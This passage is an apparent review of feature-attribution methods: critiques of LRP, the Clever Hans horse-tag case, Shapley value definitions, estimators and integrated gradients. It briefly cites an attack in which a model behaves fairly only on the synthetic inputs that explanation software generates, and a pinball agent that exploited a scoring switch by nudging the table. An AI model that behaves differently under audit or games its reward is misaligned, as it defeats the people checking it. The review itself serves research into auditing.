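Samek and colleagues see the theory as a strength because it lets users choose a rule by choosing a sensible root point. For instance, a layer that receives only positive values should have a root point with positive values. They also use the theory to explain why the basic rule gives noisy maps in deep networks. Its root point is the origin, which is far from the actual data.

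*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) criticizes the assumption that relevance is proportional to a neuron's output, objecting that the two are equal only in the last layer. Samek and colleagues need the proportionality to hold only approximately. They argue that the factor relating relevance to output barely depends on the neuron's inputs, because two nested sums dilute the inputs' effect. This makes the approximation plausible but doesn't bound the error.

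Sixt and Landgraf (2022) raised a more fundamental objection in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies on the same linear piece as the input. They proved that expanding layer by layer doesn't relax this condition.

In the first case, the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, so the layer-by-layer calculation reduces to the gradient at the input times the difference between the input and the root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input, the method whose noisiness the theory was meant to overcome.

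In the second case, the root points move with the input. Suppose the relevance of a neuron is w · (a − ã), where a is its input and ã is the root point. The next step down uses the slope of this expression with respect to a, which is w · (1 − ã′), where ã′ is the rate at which the root point moves as a changes. The theory doesn't restrict that rate, so one can choose it to give the slope any value and thereby justify any heatmap.

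Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the root points of the usual rules fall, using a small three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only about 39% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, a necessary condition for lying on the same linear piece. About 14% produced the same output as the input, which left no difference in output to explain. The network was untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about networks in use. But the experiment shows that the standard rules can violate the theory's condition, and larger networks can have far more linear pieces for a root point to cross.

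Every LRP rule still gives a definite result, but this critique removes a reason for trusting one result over another. Sixt and Landgraf contrast LRP with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a certain set of axioms. They quote a 2019 overview in which LRP's developers advise users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". Understandability is a reasonable goal for a picture, but we can't use it to decide whether (6, 0) or (5, 1) better describes the network.

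### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the class

A more practical problem with the positive-only rule is that its heatmaps can look almost the same whichever class they are meant to explain. Gu and colleagues applied the rule to three well-known image classifiers, with the special pixel rule in the first layer. For each picture, they made one heatmap for each of the network's three most probable classes and a fourth for a random group of ten other classes. All four were almost identical and marked the same foreground objects.

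Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the mathematical reason. Under the positive-only rule, every neuron divides its relevance into shares that are never negative, and repeating this over many layers erases the information about where the relevance started. In a network with two neurons per layer, for example, the left neuron might pass 60% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 40% to the right one, while the right neuron does the reverse. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left-to-right split is 60 to 40 after one layer and about 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is about 49.6 to 50.4. After a few more layers, we could hardly tell the two cases apart.

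Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting list of relevances into a multiple of the same pattern. Programs rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the multiple. The last layer, which decides between the classes, then has almost no influence on the heatmap. Negative shares can prevent this, and the basic rule doesn't have the problem.

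They tested the effect on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two deep image classifiers. When they replaced the correct class with a random one, the affected methods produced maps whose structural similarity to the originals was very close to 1, the value for identical images. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 was also affected. Larger values avoided the problem in some cases but made the maps noisy. The same methods also failed a randomisation test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes.

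Few people noticed this problem, partly because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the standard image collections usually show one object per picture, so a map that marks the foreground looks right for the correct class. It is also easy to blame the network for a strange map. Sixt and colleagues add that some uses may not suffer much. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local signs of the disease may be all a viewer needs.

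### How the developers have responded

The developers had already noticed some insensitivity to the class, and their main remedy is to combine rules. One combination, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, produces maps that do change with the class. Sixt and colleagues found that the improvement on VGG-16 was limited, because the upper layers could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to adjusting the brightness of squares in an 8-by-8 grid. The combination didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50, because the late convolutional layers mix information from the whole picture.

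Gu and colleagues proposed a contrastive version of LRP. It computes a second map for everything except the class in question, subtracts it from the map for that class and keeps only the positive values. The result distinguishes between classes, so it may suit someone who wants to know why the network predicted "zebra" rather than another class. Sixt and colleagues object that the method only subtracts two nearly identical maps and doesn't fix the underlying problem.

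Some of LRP's developers also disputed how much the problem matters. On CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about simple scenes, they found that the positive-only rule marked the right objects, and they suggested that the failure might mainly affect extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap changed when they asked a different question, but not when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. In this architecture, information about the question enters below the final layers, so it can change the heatmap even if those layers have no effect on it. Sixt and colleagues had also found almost complete convergence in a network with only six layers, which counts against the suggestion about depth.

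A newer line of work tries to say more exactly what LRP measures. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, assign relevance to complete paths through the network, from a feature through one neuron per layer to the output. The relevances of all the paths add up to 1, and the relevance of a neuron is the sum over the paths that pass through it. Under the basic rule, the worked example has four paths:

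- x₁ through h₁: 2/6
- x₂ through h₁: 1/6
- x₁ through h₂: 4/6
- x₂ through h₂: −1/6

The paths show that the zero for x₂ comes from two effects of equal size that cancel. This helps in reading an LRP result and makes relevances comparable across layers. But it doesn't settle which rule to use, because the framework covers any propagation method that conserves relevance. Xiong and colleagues, who include two developers of deep Taylor decomposition, still cite that theory as the mathematical justification of LRP.

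### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

LRP's best-known success was revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named this kind of failure after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures with 20 types of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. LRP also has rules for Fisher vector classifiers.

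The two models were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 82% and 80%. In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed it in years of using the collection.

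Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the hypothesis suggested by the heatmap by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the tag changes the Fisher vector model's output.

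Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis. It computes a heatmap for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones for people to inspect. For horses, it found four groups: one for the animal and its rider, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag (one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures).

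The procedure also revealed a fault in the network that manual inspection had missed. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers again tested this directly, and changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the output.

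The rule behind the heatmaps makes that test more important. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1 in Bach's notation, a setting that Sixt and colleagues later found to be nearly insensitive to the class. A map can evidently point to a real fault without being specific to one class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests this is because such maps represent the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. If so, they could show that the borders matter but would be a poor guide to which class the borders support.

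The study also covered networks that play video games. In a pinball game, the heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. Recorded games explain this, since the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it indefinitely. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the researchers tracked relevance over the course of training. It rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and then, after about 40 to 50 rounds of training, on the tunnels at the sides of the wall, which let the ball score from behind. Maps of the plain gradient showed no weight on the tunnels at any stage.

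### Running LRP on newer networks

LRP needs a rule for every kind of layer, and new architectures keep introducing new kinds. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) addresses this with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for elementary operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Deep learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow the record backwards without changes to the model. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 recorded steps in 15 architectures, including speech and language models.

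The main technical obstacle was that the software doesn't save every value LRP needs. For c = a + b, it can compute the gradient without saving a or b, because both slopes are 1, but LRP needs a and b to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues down the record until it finds values from which it can reconstruct a and b, and then divides the relevance.

On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on a test that changes features in order of relevance and measures how the output responds, compared with 1.69 for a specialised LRP program. This suggests that a general program can be convenient without being less accurate, but its users still have to choose rules. For an addition a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of a and b. Bach and colleagues warned against this kind of division in 2015 because it hides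 which terms lower the sum.

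## Choosing and computing a Shapley value

Shapley values divide the difference between the model's output for an input and a baseline output fairly among the input's features. An analyst who uses LRP has to pick a rule first, whereas the theory of Shapley values derives its rule from properties that a fair division should have. Only one formula has all these properties, but to use it we must first define the model's output when we know only some of the features. Several definitions are reasonable, and they lead to different attributions.

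### The formula and its axioms

The refused loan is small enough to calculate in full. The score was min(I − C, 10) − D. The applicant had an income of 34, living costs of 20 and repayments of 12, against averages of 26, 18 and 5. Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have the average values. To find the Shapley value of income, we add it to every set that lacks it:

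| Features already at the applicant's values | Score without income | Score with income | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Living costs | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/6 |
| Debt | −4 | −2 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Living costs and debt | −6 | −2 | 4 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the gains is 3, the value found earlier by going through the orders. For n features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

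The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Income comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, state as follows:

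- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Null player:** a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

Linearity has less to do with fairness than the other axioms, but it is convenient. For example, if a model averages the outputs of many smaller models, its attributions should be the average of theirs.

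Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP from a different list of properties. Besides completeness, they required that missing features get zero and that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. They claimed that symmetry then follows automatically. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. Suppose a model multiplies three features that are all 1 in this input but almost always 0 in the data. The Shapley values are about 1/3 each. A rule that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but gives almost everything to x₃, so symmetry has to be a separate requirement.

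A more serious limit is that Shapley's theorem takes v, the payoff for every group of players, as given. A network defines only f, so an analyst has to construct v from it. The division is unique once v is chosen, but the analyst can't cite the theorem to defend that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the range of possible constructions makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models, which is too strong if the analyst has a reason for a particular v.

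### Four ways to handle a missing feature

The main versions of v(S) differ in how they treat the features outside S:

- The **single-baseline** version gives them the values of one reference input: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- The **interventional** version takes them from many real cases and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It ignores any relationship between these values and the known ones.
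- The **conditional** version averages only over cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The **causal** version asks what the average output would be if someone set the features in S to these values in the world and the other features responded: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The interventional and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. They differ most when one feature is a copy of another. For example, suppose the model is f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the dataset. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 1 in the case we want to explain. The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

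| Version | v if we know only x₁ | v if we know only x₂ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Interventional | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the interventional version, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at its average, so x₂ adds nothing in either order. In the conditional version, if x₂ is 1 then x₁ must be 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole increase of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

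The causal answer depends on facts outside the model and the data. If a third factor causes both features, changing x₂ doesn't affect x₁, and the attributions are again (1, 0). *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also separates each feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part through other features. The half unit that x₂ gets when it causes x₁ is entirely indirect.

Another proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, can average only over orders that put causes before their effects, which gives up the symmetry axiom. With the conditional v and x₂ as the cause of x₁, the result is (0, 1), so all the credit goes to a feature that the model doesn't use. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) see it as a significant limitation that the result depends so heavily on how much an analyst already knows about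 the causes.

### Choosing the comparison

The single-baseline version gives zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline value, so an explanation that uses a black baseline misses dark parts of a picture. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, saw this bias in a classifier of small photographs, and it disappeared when they used 1,000 random baselines. They also proved that interventional Shapley values are the average of the single-baseline values over all baselines.

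The same paper shows how the comparison group can change a medical explanation. A network predicted the risk of death for a 67-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex were the main reasons for his high predicted risk. When he was compared with men over 60, neither mattered any more, and his risk was not obviously a cause for concern. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor would probably want the comparison with men over 60. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline deliberately to suit the question. For a refused loan, the baseline could match the applicant on features such as age, so that the entire difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant can change.

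Software that draws each missing feature separately from the data computes yet another version of the Shapley value. Suppose a model multiplies two features, and half the data points are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output is 0.5. If a program draws the two features separately, it creates cases such as (0, 1), and the average falls to 0.25. At the input (1, 1), the attributions add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

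### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Researchers have disagreed about the copied feature since 2019. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend (1, 0) with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers a program receives. The characteristics may affect one another, but the numbers cause the output, and we can change one number without changing the rest. Changing x₂ alone never changes the output of f = x₁, so x₂ should get an attribution of 0.

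Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and then assumed independent features to simplify the calculation, so their general-purpose algorithm estimates interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that this supposed approximation is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve it by estimating the conditional version made it worse.

They also compared the two versions on linear models and found larger errors for the conditional one. But they measured error against a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional answer. The experiment therefore shows how much the versions differ in practice, but not which is right.

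Sundararajan and Najmi's examples are more persuasive because they don't assume the answer. In one, the model is 100x + y and the data contain three equally likely points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With x fixed at 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the model's output, but the conditional attribution of y falls from about 16 to about −8. This is because y is 0 only when x is 1, so conditioning on y = 0 raises the expected value of x, which has a much larger effect on the output. A reader who saw only the attributions could conclude that the model penalises high values of y.

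One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version can create impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature while keeping the others almost always produces an impossible case. Nothing similar appeared in the training data, but the model's output for that case still affects the attributions. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, argues that interventional values can therefore be misleading when features depend strongly on each other.

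People can also exploit these impossible cases. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack in which a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that the explanation software generates, so the attributions make the model look fair.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also cites the argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This argument is convincing if v(S) is supposed to be our best guess of the output after we *learn* the values in S. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to be the average output after we *set* those values. Most of the dispute is about this difference, and the axioms of probability don't determine which version an analyst needs.

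Chen and colleagues argue that a loan applicant needs an explanation faithful to the model, while a biologist needs one faithful to the data, and they ran an experiment for each case. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For a linear model, this result nearly follows from the definition, because a feature's interventional value is the amount the score changes when that feature moves to its average.

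In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use few features. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also give credit to genes that the model left out but that correlate with genes it used. When they fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, the interventional values spread credit over correlated genes too. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

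Conditional values can also expose proxies. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of their mortality model, but the conditional version still gave it credit because it is correlated with features that the model did use. An auditor might similarly want a protected characteristic to get credit when a bank has removed it from its data but kept close substitutes. But a nonzero conditional value doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Chen and colleagues also note that simple correlations can reveal substitutes.

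Another awkward property of the conditional version, derived by Kumar and colleagues, is that listing a copy of one feature can change another feature's attribution. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with a mean of 0 and a value of 1. Each gets an attribution of 0.5. If we also list C, an exact copy of B, their formulas raise A's attribution to 2/3 and give B and C 1/6 each, so the combined share of B and C falls to 1/3. The model's output is still the same for every real case. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list C will therefore report different importance for A.

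Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, show that someone can manipulate even accurately computed conditional values through the model's behaviour on rare inputs. They propose a compromise, Joint Baseline Shapley, derived from axioms about both the model and the data density. It resists such manipulation but violates some axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi consider desirable.

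The interventional version is the better-supported choice for explaining a particular network, and Chen and colleagues recommend fidelity to the model for most uses of explainable AI. The argument for it is weakest when the features are strongly dependent. In that case, an analyst should examine some of the artificial inputs and consider whether the network's output for them is meaningful.

### Four functions with the same Shapley values

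Even after we choose a value function, different models can get identical attributions. The table shows four functions of two features at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Function | At (0, 0) | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) | At (1, 1) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
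| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the first three functions, the feature that comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders. For the last function, each feature adds 0.5 in both orders. All four functions treat x₁ and x₂ alike, so the symmetry axiom requires equal shares. The efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to 1, so each must be 0.5.

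The attributions don't show that when x₁ is 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the average by half a unit but doesn't change the other three outputs. An interaction index, which scores pairs of features, would distinguish the average from the other three. Those three have the same values at all four inputs in the table, so telling them apart requires querying other inputs.

### Sampling orders and fitting a regression

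Exact calculation requires v for every set of features, and n features form 2ⁿ sets. The loan example needed 8 values, but 20 features need about a million and 30 about a billion. The interventional version also averages over background cases, so using 100 of them takes 100 model runs per set. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit of full enumeration at 20 to 25 features. To reduce the number of features in an image, analysts often group pixels into patches, called superpixels, and treat each patch as one feature.

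The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds. The estimate's average error is zero, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the loan example, income adds 2 in half of the orders and 4 in the other half, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 1. The standard error is therefore 0.1 after 100 random orders and 0.05 after 400.

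Pairing each order with its reverse can make sampling much more efficient, and is one of several improvements that Rozemberczki and colleagues review. Income comes before living costs in one order of every pair and after them in the other, so its average contribution over any pair is exactly 3. A single pair gives all three Shapley values for the loan without error. One pair isn't enough for models with more complicated interactions, but pairing can still reduce the error.

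KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that the sum of the numbers for the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S) − v(no features). The squared error for each set has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the attributions to add up to the whole gap. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME fits the same kind of regression with weights that its inventors chose by intuition, so it generally gives different numbers.

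For the loan, the regression gives coefficients of 3, −1 and −7, but these don't reproduce every score. For instance, income alone raises the score by 2, although its coefficient is 3. The interaction between income and living costs causes these differences.

In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the sets. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that the resulting estimates have a small bias but a much lower variance than those from a comparable unbiased estimator. Sampling each set together with its complement made the estimates converge about ten times faster. A single run doesn't show how large its error is, so an analyst should repeat the estimation with different random draws before interpreting a small difference between two features.

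Conditional values require a model of how the features depend on each other. Counting matching cases in the data isn't enough, because continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If every value in an input is unique in the data, knowing any one feature identifies the case. The first feature in any order then gets the whole gap, so all the features get equal shares regardless of the model being explained.

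Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in a linear model of diabetes fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Treating similar values as matches helps, but the result then depends on how similar the values must be.

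Another approach is to train a second network to predict the output from incomplete inputs. Yeh and colleagues proved that a network that fits a finite dataset as well as possible reproduces the matching method and all its faults, unless something keeps it from overfitting. Sampling from an estimated distribution avoids this problem but takes 10 to 100 runs of the model for each set. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses large existing networks trained to make predictions from tables.

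### Shortcuts for trees and networks

TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for decision trees and sums of trees because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, which lets the algorithm handle large groups of feature sets at once. The original version estimated conditional expectations from the number of training cases in each leaf. Sundararajan and Najmi found its assumptions unclear, and its developer told them that it implicitly assumes the distribution "generated by the tree". The shap library later moved to the interventional version, so TreeSHAP values reported in two papers may be different quantities.

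No such shortcut is known for neural networks in general. DeepSHAP, another method from Lundberg and Lee, computes Shapley values for small parts of a network and passes them backwards, much as LRP passes relevance. The result can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃ by first multiplying x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, DeepSHAP gives half the output to x₃ and a quarter each to x₁ and x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets half. The true Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases.

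Ancona, Öztireli and Gross approximate the Shapley values for the whole network instead. For each possible set size, they treat the choice of features as random and pass the mean and variance of every neuron's value forward through the layers. The number of runs then grows polynomially with the number of features. On three datasets, the approximations were better than those of other attribution methods.

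*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer can find exact single-baseline and interventional values in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees that predict a number. For the same models, conditional values based on a finite dataset are NP-hard to compute exactly, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

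Even the single-baseline version is hard to compute for several kinds of neural network. One proof uses a weighted vote, in which a motion passes if the total weight of the votes in favour reaches a quota. Finding out whether a particular voter can ever change the result is known to be hard. A small network can compute the result of such a vote, and a voter's Shapley value shows whether they can ever change it, so a fast way to compute Shapley values would also solve the voting problem quickly. Tree ensembles that classify by majority vote are hard for related reasons.

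*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing a model's average output, and that the same is true of some other ways of dividing credit.

These are worst-case results, and many networks are easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds for interventional and single-baseline values. Its algorithm uses tools for proving properties of networks to bound the output over a group of feature sets at once. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the group into sets with and without a certain feature and bounds each part separately. Where the network behaves linearly across a group, the bounds meet and no more splitting is necessary.

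In one test, the researchers divided an image of a handwritten digit into 64 superpixels, which form more than 10¹⁹ sets. The algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many of the sets. On tabular data, it found exact values for up to 25 features, while the standard enumeration program ran out of memory beyond 20. With 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output, which is too coarse to rank features with small attributions. On three other datasets with fewer features, it failed to reach this precision within ten minutes.

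Exact values also let us test the estimators on networks. LeverageSHAP, a newer method that samples the sets differently, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP. The accuracy of TreeMSR, another recent estimator, varied widely between datasets. A single run of KernelSHAP was faster than the exact method, but on one dataset, repeating it 100 times to measure its variability took 346 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds.

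### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the enumeration of sets by changing all the features together. Each feature's attribution is its average slope along the straight line from baseline to input, multiplied by its total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the loan example, income after living costs rises from 8 to 14 along this line and reaches the cap of 10 a third of the way. The slope with respect to income is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so income, which rises by 8, gets an attribution of 8 · 1/3 ≈ 2.67. Living costs get −0.67 and debt gets −7. The total is −5, the same as for the Shapley values of 3, −1 and −7.

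Sundararajan and Najmi relate the Shapley value to integrated gradients. Each order of adding features is a path from baseline to input that changes one feature at a time, and the Shapley value averages over all such paths. Suppose we cut each feature's change into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player. In a random order of steps, the features advance at nearly the same pace, so the path stays close to the straight line from baseline to input. If the function is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches that feature's integrated gradient as the steps get smaller. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value.

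Single-baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients also differ in one axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, apart from technical conditions, each is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, zero attribution for unused features, independence from units of measurement and one further property. For single-baseline Shapley values, this property is that if raising a feature's value never lowers the model's output, it never lowers that feature's attribution either. For integrated gradients, it is that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.

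For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divide this output into 180 and 36, in the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Proportional shares seem natural when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as two sources of income, but it is less clear why they should matter for features such as blood pressure and age.

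The straight line also determines which inputs the method tests. With a black baseline, the line passes through darker versions of the whole picture, while computing Shapley values requires pictures in which some patches are black and others are unchanged. The darker versions usually look more realistic, though they may still differ from anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives to the straight line, including paths through blurred versions of the picture and paths that adapt to the model. Each changes the attributions, so the choice of path, like the choice of baseline, helps define what the attributions measure.

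The computing time for integrated gradients depends on how many points along the line the program evaluates, and each evaluation gives the slopes for all the features at once. An analyst can check whether there are enough points by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual gap in output. The method doesn't work for tree ensembles because it needs slopes, and their output changes only in jumps. If a function has bends, the line can also run along a bend, where the slope is undefined. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has a bend all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a program may give each feature half of the change in output or give all of it to one feature, depending on how it handles ties.

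## When attributions and response curves reveal the shape of a function

Shapley values for one input can't distinguish a product from a minimum or an average. But attributions for many inputs contain more information, and for some models they determine the function exactly. To identify these models, we need to separate each feature's own effect from its interactions with other features.

### Splitting a function into parts

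We can write any function of d features as a constant, plus one part for each feature, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x₁, …, x_d)

Statisticians call this decomposition a functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. The constant is the average output. The part for feature i is the average output with xᵢ fixed, minus the constant. The part for a pair is the average output with both features fixed, minus the constant and the two single-feature parts, so it contains only the interaction. Larger groups work the same way. With d features, there are 2ᵈ parts in total.

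*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "average" here, which correspond to the single-baseline, interventional and conditional value functions. In the interventional and conditional versions, if the features are independent, the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the parts.

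For the refused loan, with the average applicant as the baseline, the parts are:

| Part | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Constant (the average applicant's score) | 3 |
| Income | 2 |
| Living costs | −2 |
| Debt | −7 |
| Income and living costs together | 2 |
| All other groups | 0 |

The higher income alone adds 2 and the higher living costs alone subtract 2, but the two changes together add 2 instead of 0. With the higher income, the applicant has so much left over that the output stays at the cap even with the extra living costs.

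The parts depend on the data as well as the function. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages 0, their product x₁x₂ has only a pair part. If each averages 1 instead, x₁x₂ has a constant part of 1, single-feature parts x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1, and a pair part (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).

When features depend on each other, simple averaging no longer isolates the interactions. One remedy is to require each part of the function to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of that part's features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for these parts. The formula applies to continuous features if no combination of values within their ranges is too rare, so it doesn't cover cases where one feature copies another.

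### How the Shapley value loses the form

The Shapley value of a feature is its own part, plus half of every pair part it belongs to, a third of every three-feature part, and so on:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) f₁…d

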